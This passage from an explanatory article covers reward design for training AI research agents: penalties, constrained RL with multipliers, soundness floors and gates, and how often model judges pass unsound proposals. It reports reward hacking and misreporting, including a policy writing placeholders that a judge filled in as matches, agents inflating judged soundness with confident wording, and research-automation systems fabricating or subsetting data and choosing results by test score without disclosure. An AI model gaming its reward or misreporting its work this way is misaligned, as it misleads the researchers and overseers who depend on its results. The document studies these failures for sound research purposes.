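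| Taste reward | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

Removing the penalties hurt results the most by far, which is surprising because Terra was the judge and the taste reward imitates Terra's own ratings. The most likely explanation is that a policy trained on taste alone learned to exploit errors in the taste model, which picked the right idea in only 77% of the pairs that Terra had clearly ranked. Using taste scores to choose the best of eight ideas from the untrained policy doesn't seem to have helped either. The trained policy beat those selected ideas in 60 of 76 comparisons, the same number as when the untrained policy wrote a single idea. But Gu and colleagues publish no ideas or quality scores from the version without penalties, so this explanation is a guess.

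The result for neutral rewriting is weak, because a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 would occur about one time in seven even if Terra had no preference.

All of these judgments came from Terra, the model whose preferences the policy had learned to satisfy. The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own policies with GPT-4.1's and preferred TIGER's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 pairs, but they saw none of the reduced versions. The ablation also removed the five quality penalties together, so it's unclear whether one of them accounted for most of the effect. It didn't vary the coefficients or try another aggregation rule. The ablation is good evidence that a second judge helps, but it provides very little evidence about whether that judge's scores should enter the reward as fixed penalties.

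### A price that training adjusts

TIGER sets its penalty in advance, at 0.25 per quality point. A developer who wants papers with an average soundness of at least 3 can't easily tell which penalty will produce them, and the right penalty may change as the agent improves. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer specify the minimum score and has the training algorithm set the penalty.

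With $M$ for merit and $S$ for soundness, the problem is to maximize average merit, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]$, over policies $\pi$ for which average soundness, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[S]$, is at least 3. The usual method combines the goal and the floor in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]+\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[S]-3\right),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price per point of soundness. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and the multiplier to decrease it. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out such a procedure for GRPO. It starts with $\lambda=0$ and repeats these steps:

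1. The policy writes a batch of outputs, and the judge scores them on every criterion.
2. The algorithm computes the batch's average soundness, $\bar S$, and updates the multiplier to $\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(3-\bar S)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises when soundness is below the floor and falls when it is above.
3. The algorithm computes separate advantages for merit and soundness, adds the soundness advantage multiplied by $\lambda$ to the merit advantage, and updates the policy.

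The example below uses a simpler version, in which GRPO gets the single reward $M+\lambda S$. The $-3\lambda$ in the Lagrangian is the same for every paper, so it cancels, as TIGER's −5 does. Constrained training therefore also uses a weighted sum at each step, but it keeps changing the weight $\lambda$ until the average $S$ meets the floor.

### The four papers with a floor on average soundness

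Suppose the agent can write any of the four invented papers and begins by writing them equally often. To make the steps easy to follow, assume that after each update it switches entirely to whichever paper earns the most. With a step size of 0.2, training goes as follows:

| Batch | What the agent writes | Average soundness | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four equally often | 2.5 | 0.10 |
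| 2 | Paper 4 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Paper 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Paper 4 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Paper 4 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Paper 3 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Paper 4 | 2 | 0.90 |

From there, the agent alternates between Papers 3 and 4. A real policy changes more gradually, and there is one point at which both it and the multiplier can stop moving. The multiplier stays put only if average soundness is exactly 3. The agent is content to write both papers only if they earn the same reward:

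$$2.5+4\lambda = 4+2\lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 0.75$$

With this weight on soundness, Papers 3 and 4 each get a reward of 5.5, Paper 1 gets 5.25 and Paper 2 gets 4.75. The agent writes Papers 3 and 4 equally often, so its average soundness is 3, which meets the floor, and its average merit is 3.25. Paper 1 also meets the floor, but its merit is only 3.0. The mixture therefore correctly solves the problem as stated, even though half of the agent's papers have a soundness of 2.

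As with fixed weights, no multiplier would have led the agent to Paper 1. Paper 4 gets a higher reward than Paper 1 when the multiplier is below 0.75, and Paper 3 does when it is above 0.75. Constrained training searches among weighted sums of the criteria, so for each prompt it can only favour papers that some weighted sum would rank first.

Using the final multiplier as a fixed weight would not reproduce the result either. With the weight on soundness fixed at 0.75, an agent that wrote only Paper 4 would earn the same reward as one that wrote the even mixture. The multiplier has to respond to the average to keep the agent at that mixture.

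### Constrained training of language models since 2023

The approach is older than research agents. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on a reward learned from people's preferences. The goal was to stop the model from increasing a reward past the point where it still tracks quality.

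Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model even then, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the wording overlapped with the real next line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward value at the peak a proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of reward values differed from the two proxy points measured separately.

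The team then used the best combination as a pair of thresholds. The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both rewards at their thresholds, neither above nor below. A version that let the rewards exceed the thresholds did almost as well. Both did better than fixed weights, even though the team had tuned those weights over ten runs, the same number they used to find the thresholds. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse. When training continued for three times as long, the constrained policy was more stable than one trained with fixed weights.

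These findings come from one small model, one task and two rewards, and Moskovitz and colleagues chose the thresholds with the same automatic measure they later used to compare the methods. They also acknowledge that their algorithm guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, not for the final policy. When the agent alternates between Papers 3 and 4, for example, it meets the floor over many batches, but a developer who stops after batch 7 gets an agent that writes only Paper 4. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for training with several minimum thresholds.

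The ceilings may be the most useful part of the 2023 work for research agents. If real soundness is hard to achieve, the multiplier rises, which increases the reward for raising the judged score with confident wording. A ceiling on the presentation score would remove the incentive to keep polishing, but the developer would need human grades to know where to set it.

A more recent method uses GRPO. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested it on driving in simulation. A planner with 3 billion parameters had to make progress along its route comfortably while avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and keeping to the right direction of travel. The constrained version treated these last three as rules, each with a target of 99% compliance. The table gives results on held-out scenes, where 1 is the best possible score:

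| Training | Staying on the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Hand-tuned weights | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the planner made more progress than the constrained planner but stayed in the drivable area far less often, even with hand-tuned weights that put 80% of the total on staying there. The constrained planner still missed the 99% target for staying in the area. Using the overall score itself as the reward, which drops to zero after any serious violation, produced a score of only 0.612.

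Girgis and colleagues found a similar pattern on school mathematics problems, where they rewarded short answers and set a target for correctness. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. The separately normalized sum from *GDPO* produced answers half as long, but only 76.8% were correct. An older constrained algorithm, built on proximal policy optimization, reached 89.1%, so the advantage seems to come from the constraint rather than from GRPO.

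Girgis and colleagues normalize each criterion before applying the multipliers. If the algorithm instead added the criteria together and then normalized the total, raising one multiplier would change the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, and with it the influence of every other criterion. In the driving experiment, a planner trained that way kept making more progress while getting worse at staying in the drivable area, even after the drivable-area rule had received nearly all the weight. Normalizing first also means that the multiplier compares standard deviations instead of points. In a group that contains only Papers 3 and 4, normalized merit and normalized soundness are exact opposites, so the multiplier would settle at 1 rather than 0.75.

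As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a research agent trained with a floor and a multiplier on its review criteria. The evidence comes from conversation, driving and mathematics. In driving and mathematics, a program can check whether the model broke a rule, whereas a soundness floor would depend on a judge that the agent may be able to mislead.

### Floors on the average and floors on each paper

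Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe the weakness of average floors in chatbot safety. Many chatbot developers follow Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below zero. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. A compensatory rule allows the same trade between criteria instead of outputs.

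They also observed this in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer, but when they replaced the constraint with a penalty on every unsafe response, the number of unsafe responses fell.

Other researchers have found large gaps between average and worst cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports that in three simulated navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit set for the average over all episodes. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on average harm still allows some outputs to exceed any given level of harm, as long as they make up a small enough share of the total.

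Later versions of Safe RLHF differ in how much they rely on the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint. This would not rule out the even mixture of Papers 3 and 4. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the full range of costs with that of a reference model and aims to make high costs less likely. For soundness, this would discourage a research agent from writing more papers below any given soundness score than it did before training.

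Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of failures directly. They do this in supervised fine-tuning, but the pass-or-fail costs that Girgis and colleagues use have the same effect in reinforcement learning. If an output costs 1 when it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, the average cost is simply the share of outputs that break it. For the four invented papers, the different floors lead to these results:

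| Requirement | What the agent writes | Average merit | Lowest soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average soundness of at least 3 | Papers 3 and 4 equally often | 3.25 | 2 |
| Soundness of at least 3 in 95% of papers | 95% Paper 1, 5% Paper 2 or 4 | 3.05 | 1 or 2 |
| Soundness of at least 3 in every paper | Paper 1 | 3.00 | 3 |

Limiting the share of failures makes bad papers rare, but doesn't limit how bad they can be. The agent earns the same reward whether the 5% of papers allowed to fail are like the unsound Paper 2 or like Paper 4, because the two have equal merit and both count as failures.

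To enforce a floor on every paper, Peng and colleagues' method would charge only for the shortfall:

$$r = M-\lambda\max(0,\ 3-S)$$

A soundness of 4 earns no credit here, so Paper 3 can't offset the penalty on Paper 4. The rewards are 3 for Paper 1, $4-2\lambda$ for Paper 2, 2.5 for Paper 3 and $4-\lambda$ for Paper 4. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the solid Paper 1 ranks first. No weighted sum of the scores could rank it first. Requiring every paper to meet the floor lowers the agent's average merit by a quarter of a point compared with the even mixture.

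A laboratory might prefer a floor on the average if it would rather have a mixture of rigorous small studies and rough ambitious ones than a steady supply of solid papers, particularly if people check the ambitious ones before relying on them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also constrains the average, arguing that enforcing a constraint on every response would make training brittle. It replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit.

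Judging errors make a floor on every paper harder to use than a floor on the average. With an average floor, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. With a floor on each paper, scores that are too low are penalized, and scores that are too high don't make up for them. Suppose the judge's soundness score for Paper 1 is one point too low a fifth of the time and one point too high equally often. Its average score is still 3, but its average shortfall is 0.2. If the algorithm adjusts the multiplier to the average shortfall, the multiplier never falls, because a shortfall can't be negative, and it keeps rising as long as the agent writes Paper 1. Once the multiplier passes 2.5, the agent does better with Paper 3, which stays above the floor even when the judge scores it a point too low. Noise in the judge's scores therefore leads the agent to write only rigorous papers on small questions,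 with a merit of 2.5. A developer can reduce this effect by averaging several soundness scores for each paper before applying the floor, or by capping the multiplier and accepting that some papers will fall short.

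## Soundness as a pass-or-fail gate: the debate-based reward for research ideas

Under a shortfall penalty, a paper loses reward in proportion to how far it falls below the floor. Under a gate, it loses everything. With $M$ for merit and $S$ for soundness as before, a gate with a minimum of 3 is

$$r=\begin{cases}M & \text{if } S\ge 3\\ 0 & \text{if } S<3\end{cases}$$

| | Soundness | Merit | Reward | GRPO advantage |
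|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | +1.17 |
| Paper 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Paper 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.81 |
| Paper 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 0 | −0.99 |

The solid Paper 1 ranks first, the rigorous Paper 3 ranks second, and Papers 2 and 4 tie at zero. The rule works only if every merit score is above zero. On a scale from −2 to 2, like the one TIGER's PhD researchers used, a sound paper with a negative merit score would get a negative reward and rank below an unsound paper, which gets zero.

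Raising soundness above the minimum does not increase the reward. Suppose an agent has a paper with a soundness of 4 and cuts a replication to make room for a clearer explanation. Soundness drops to 3, which still passes, presentation rises from 3 to 4, and the reward goes up by half a point. Training would favour such cuts until the agent's papers cluster near the minimum soundness score.

Random errors in the judge's scores give the agent some reason to aim above the passing threshold. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a paper with a true soundness of 3 passes half the time, one at 3.5 passes 84% of the time, and one at 4 passes 98% of the time. If each paper has a merit of 3, the expected rewards are 1.50, 2.52 and 2.93. The first half point of margin therefore adds 1.02 to the expected reward, and the second adds 0.41.

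### Two Analysts and an Evaluator

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a model using only a pass-or-fail gate as the reward. The model reads a research question, proposes a method for answering it, and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The questions came from accepted papers, 320 from ICLR 2024 and 2,156 from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference. Each question states the problem a paper addressed but doesn't hint at the paper's solution.

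The judge consists of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each with different instructions. All three receive the question, the original paper's abstract and the new idea. Two Analysts break the abstract and the idea into their main methodological parts, compare them, and respond to each other's arguments. An Evaluator then reads the discussion and decides whether the idea has essentially the same core method and contribution as the paper. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

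The Analysts don't have to agree, because the Evaluator makes its own decision. In one published example, one Analyst argued for rejecting an idea because it left out a theoretical guarantee and an application. The other argued that these were secondary, the first agreed, and the idea received a reward of 1. Although the reward is binary, the standard for a match is fairly loose. The Evaluator's instructions are to accept an idea if some main parts align and others differ.

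This gate tests soundness only indirectly. The original paper passed peer review, so an idea that matches it probably rests on a workable method. But the judge has to ignore datasets, metrics and evaluation, where many soundness problems arise. A sound idea also gets 0 if it differs from the paper's. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may favour proposals that resemble known work over original ones.

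### Perfect precision and low recall

The team compared more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled as matching or not matching the original paper. Precision is the share of accepted ideas that match, and recall is the share of matching ideas that the judge accepts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one call | 0.85 | 0.49 |
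| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Checklist of methodological elements | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Evaluator without an Analyst | 0.78 | not reported in the text |
| Analysts without an Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator (final) | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The rows without an Analyst or an Evaluator come from an earlier design that also had a Moderator and a Critic. Salimi and colleagues chose precision over recall. They argue that missing a good idea wastes a sample, while rewarding a bad one can train the policy to take a shortcut.

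The perfect score may come partly from selection, because the team used the same 177 ideas to choose among the judges. It also appears to rest on few ideas, since the published accuracy of 0.78 implies that only about 56 matched and that the judge accepted about 17 of them.

During training, matches may be much rarer. If 5% of the policy's ideas match and the judge accepts 30% of those, correct rewards go to 1.5% of all ideas. If the judge also wrongly accepted 1% of the non-matching ideas, another 0.95% of all ideas would be rewarded, so nearly two in five rewards would be mistakes. Even with that 1% error rate, a test with about 121 non-matching ideas would show no wrong acceptances roughly three times in ten.

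### Groups in which nothing passes

Under a gate, every output in a group can fail and earn 0, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Assuming that the outputs pass or fail independently, this is how often it happens:

| Share of outputs that pass | Groups of 8 with no pass | Groups of 64 with no pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | almost none |

Salimi and colleagues used groups of eight. If 1.5% of ideas are correctly rewarded, as in the example above, 89% of such groups would contain none. Larger groups help, but the policy has to generate more outputs and the judge has to evaluate them.

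When exactly one output in a group of eight passes, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. A dull paper that barely passes gets the same advantage as an excellent one, and so does an unsound paper that passes by mistake. In that last case, the group's entire training signal comes from the mistake.

Something similar happened in an early training run. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. It rose because the policy had learned to write placeholders such as "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which had access to the original abstract, filled in the missing idea, compared its own text with the abstract, and reported a match.

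The team found the exploit by reading outputs that had earned a 1, and they changed the judge to stop it. It might have arisen under a different rule too, because the flaw was in the judging. But when honest attempts almost never earn a reward, training has little to reinforce except a shortcut that does.

### Higher novelty, lower feasibility

The final policy is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which the team compressed to 4 bits per parameter and trained with Dr. GRPO. A larger Qwen2.5 model scored the policy's ideas for held-out ICLR questions from 1 to 5. Human experts scored ideas for 30 open questions that PhD candidates supplied.

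| Scorer and ideas | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, before training | 3.77 | 4.02 | 4.16 |
| Model, after training | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.46 |
| Model, after training, best of 10 | 4.28 | 3.92 | 4.55 |
| Experts, before training | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Experts, after training, best of 10 | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

Novelty and effectiveness rose while feasibility fell. The experts gave the untrained model the highest feasibility score of any system, although the paper's abstract claims an advantage on all three criteria. When the scoring model compared ideas in pairs, feasibility fell much further, from 5.00 to 1.39 on a scale where the weakest system gets 1 and the strongest gets 5.

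"Best of 10" means the trained policy wrote ten ideas and then picked the most novel, with instructions to ignore feasibility. The experts saw only ideas chosen this way, so their scores mix the effects of training and selection. But selection alone doesn't explain the lower feasibility, because the model's feasibility scores had already fallen without it.

Nothing in the reward protected feasibility, so the decline would be expected if bolder methods matched accepted papers more often. The learning algorithm also seems to matter. With proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO, feasibility rose slightly to 4.09 and novelty fell to 3.56. Salimi and colleagues attribute the decline to a known trade-off between novelty and feasibility. They didn't test a reward with a separate feasibility gate.

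### A veto on each rubric item

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, use many small gates and average the results. Their policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes a plan for reaching a research goal. A language model extracted each goal from a published paper, along with ten rubric items that a good plan should satisfy. An item might require the plan to prevent overfitting or to work with several language models.

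The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It can see the rubric and a reference solution, which the policy can't. For each item, the judge finds the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines that part violates. The guidelines require the plan to

- meet every part of the criterion,
- be specific and detailed,
- have no overlooked flaws,
- justify its reasoning,
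- use money and effort efficiently,
- raise no ethical problems, and
- stay consistent with the rest of the plan.

A single violation is enough to veto the item. If $V_j$ is the set of guidelines violated on item $j$, the reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[V_j=\varnothing]-p$$

where $p$ is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. The veto applies to the item and not to the whole plan. If test data leaks into training and the judge flags the leak under only one item, the plan can still earn 0.9 and beat a sound plan that misses two items.

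A stricter gate that required all ten items would rarely give any reward. In tests with a smaller policy, plans satisfied about 30% of the items even after training. If the items were independent, fewer than one plan in 100,000 would satisfy all ten. Good plans tend to satisfy many items, so the real share would be higher, but probably still too low to train on. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had this problem when it made credit depend on every criterion at once.

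To test the trained policy, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing its plans with those of the original model for 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
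| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original twice. According to the 2026 conference abstract of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to Grok-4-Thinking's for 59.6% of goals.

These are among the few human grades of soundness for a trained research agent, and they favour the trained model by a wide margin. But the experts found its plans more complicated, with more unnecessary steps, even though a violation of the efficiency guideline could fail any item. The judge applied that guideline poorly. Its efficiency scores rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, fell.

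The two judges' overall scores also diverged after about step 120. Later plans contained superfluous detail that may have misled the weaker judge, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

They also trained the smaller policy without the guidelines, so that an item counted whenever the plan addressed it. As graded by Claude Sonnet 4, this policy's plans satisfied 19.8% of the items, compared with 29.7% for the full method. Training without the paper-specific items gave 20.9%. The first comparison probably overstates the value of the veto, because the final grading also used the guidelines, which disadvantages a policy trained without them.

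### Soft gates and rising thresholds

A developer can keep some of the gate's effect and still give failing papers different rewards. One way is to multiply merit by a smooth function of soundness:

$$r=M\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(S-2.5)}}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steep the gate is. A high $k$ makes it almost a hard gate, and a low $k$ almost removes it.

| | Hard gate | $k=4$ | $k=1$ | $k=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
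| Paper 1 | 3.00 | 2.64 | 1.87 | 1.57 |
| Paper 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| Paper 3 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.04 | 1.44 |
| Paper 4 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.51 | 1.90 |

With $k=4$, the papers rank in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. A group that contains only papers like Papers 2 and 4 would now teach the agent to prefer the weak evidence in Paper 4 to the unsupported claims in Paper 2. Soundness above the minimum also slightly increases the reward. With $k=0.2$, the gate penalizes unsoundness so little that the two unsound papers take the top two places.

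A soft gate can still reward the wrong improvement. Suppose every paper in a group has a soundness of 2, but some are better written than others. Their rewards are all small, but because GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, it reinforces the best-written unsound paper as strongly as if the rewards were large.

A nearly lexicographic rule would prevent this by giving failing papers credit for soundness alone, for example $(S-1)/3$. Paper 2 would get 0 and Paper 4 would get 0.33, both less than any passing paper.

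Alternatively, the developer can start with a low minimum and raise it as the agent improves. With a minimum of 2, three of the four papers pass, so most groups produce an update. But Paper 4 then ranks first, so early in training the agent learns to write papers like it, which will fail when the minimum rises to 3. If the agent has nearly stopped writing anything else by then, almost every group will contain only failing papers. The developer could track the share of such groups and raise the minimum only while the agent still writes some papers that would pass the next one.

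Neither Salimi and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tried a soft gate on the whole output or a rising threshold, so the case for both rests on reasoning alone. The value of any gate depends on how well the quality it tests can be measured.

### A gate that a database can check

Gates that a program can check are the easiest to trust. In *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, the biotechnology company Owkin describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to propose targets for cancer drugs. Five judges scored each proposal for novelty, scientific rationale, druggability (whether a drug could act on the target), clinical feasibility and revenue potential.

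In early experiments, the agent proposed treating a liver cancer by targeting a gene called TREG3R, which does not exist. The proposal had a convincing biological explanation and a high novelty score. A search for earlier work on an invented gene will find nothing, so a novelty judge can score the made-up target as original. Owkin added a gate before the judges that looks up the target in gene tables and checks that the proposal fits the question. A proposal that fails gets a reward of 0.

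This check rejects invented genes however persuasive the writing is, but it tests only whether a gene exists. At one stage, Owkin's model also proposed CXCR4 as the target for every type of cancer. CXCR4 is a real gene, so the lookup alone would have accepted it. The company restored variety by penalizing the policy for moving too far from the original model.

Owkin reports that the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after 60 training steps, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5 without training. Owkin's own judges produced these scores, and the company says that novelty and clinical feasibility are noisy to score. It doesn't report how much the gate contributed.

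### How often judges pass unsound proposals

No database can show whether an experiment supports a claim, so a soundness gate usually needs a model as its judge. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this job on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. The proposals included the hypothesis and the experimental plan but not the results.

The labels came from the original reviewers' soundness scores. The 641 proposals averaging 3 or more counted as sound, and the 458 averaging 2 or less counted as unsound. The team left out papers in between and papers on which reviewers disagreed strongly. Twelve models classified each proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict prompt with instructions to reject any proposal whose design was not clearly strong.

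| Judge | Unsound passed, standard | Sound passed, standard | Unsound passed, strict | Sound passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 98.4% | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.4% | 92.5% | 16.2% | 32.4% |
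| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49.3% | 76.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

On average, judges given the standard prompt passed nearly three-quarters of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt cut this to a fifth but also led them to reject almost two-thirds of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 was the best at telling sound proposals from unsound ones under the standard prompt, but it rejected every proposal under the strict one. Using it as a gate with the strict prompt would have given them all a reward of 0, so the agent could not have learned from the reward.

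The reviewers had read complete papers, including the results, so some of the flaws they penalized may not have been visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 proposals from the plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models still passed 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

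The gate can also be sensitive to the choice of minimum score, and a minimum that sounds reasonable may reject nothing. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature before scoring a proposal from 0 to 10. On the 350 proposals for which it could score every method, a minimum of 5 or 6 let every proposal through. A minimum of 7 still passed 97% of the unsound proposals. A minimum of 8 passed 66% of the unsound proposals and 73% of the sound ones.

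Judges catch glaring errors. When the team replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with those from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But judges often passed proposals with subtler problems, even when they had identified the problems. One proposal promised a more efficient speech-processing model but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 flagged the omission, praised the baselines and standard datasets, and passed the proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the plan might cover the missing measurements implicitly.

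### Flaws that only the logs reveal

Other flaws are not visible in the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that automate research, Agent Laboratory and the second version of AI Scientist. They invented a classification task that neither system could have seen before. In one experiment, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so accuracy measured honestly should not be much above 80% or 70%, respectively.

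AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes used a small part of the dataset or made up a new one, rather than training on the test data, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

Both systems also let test results influence which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues took five completed experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. AI Scientist never chose the experiment with the weakest training and validation results before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

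The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of flaw, using 100 flawed and 100 clean projects for each kind. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code. False alarms are clean projects the model flagged as flawed.

| Flaw | Detected from paper | False alarms from paper | Detected with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
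| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor's overall accuracy was 51.4% when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% when it also saw the logs and code. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws themselves, and naturally occurring flaws may be easier or harder to find. The auditor was a small model from 2025. A stronger one would probably do better with the logs, but with only the paper it would still lack any information the paper leaves out.

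### Which unsound work training would favour

The false-pass rates in *SoundnessBench* make it possible to estimate what an imperfect gate would reward. Its sound and unsound groups happen to fit the four invented papers, since Papers 1 and 3 have a soundness of at least 3 and Papers 2 and 4 have at most 2. Multiplying each paper's merit by its chance of passing gives its expected reward:

| | Average judge, standard prompt | GPT-5.4, standard prompt | Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt |
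|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 2.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Paper 3 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 1.66 |
| Papers 2 and 4 | 2.96 | 1.42 | 1.11 |

With the average judge, the two unsound papers get the highest rewards, so the gate fails. The other two judges put the papers in the right order. An unsound paper with a merit of 4 gets a higher reward than Paper 1 whenever its chance of passing is more than three-quarters of Paper 1's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the unsound paper would need a false-pass rate above 56%, while GPT-5.4's average is 35%.

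However, an average pass rate can hide large differences between types of flaw. GPT-5.4 passed only 1% of proposals with mismatched datasets, so it must have passed proposals with other flaws much more often. An agent that tries many kinds of paper would get little reward for blatant errors and more for papers whose flaws the judge tends to pass. Judging by the published examples, those papers would have familiar benchmarks and several baselines and ablations, but no experiment that tests the central claim.

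If the judge reads only the manuscript, papers with hidden flaws would be even more likely to pass. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, 53% of papers with leaked test data would have passed, compared with 44% of clean ones. Leaked data also tends to inflate the results, which could raise the contribution score. Training an agent against such a gate could make its experiments less careful even as its papers look more careful. Nobody has trained an agent against these particular judges, so this is a prediction based on the judges' errors.

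A gate also increases the reward for fooling the soundness judge. If confident wording raises Paper 4's judged soundness from 2 to 3, the paper's reward rises by a third of a point under an equal-weight average, but by 4 points under the gate.

If judges' errors were independent, requiring three judges with GPT-5.4's error rates to agree that a proposal is sound would pass only 4% of unsound proposals, but also only 42% of sound ones. In practice, models tend to accept the same flaws, so the false-pass rate would fall by less.

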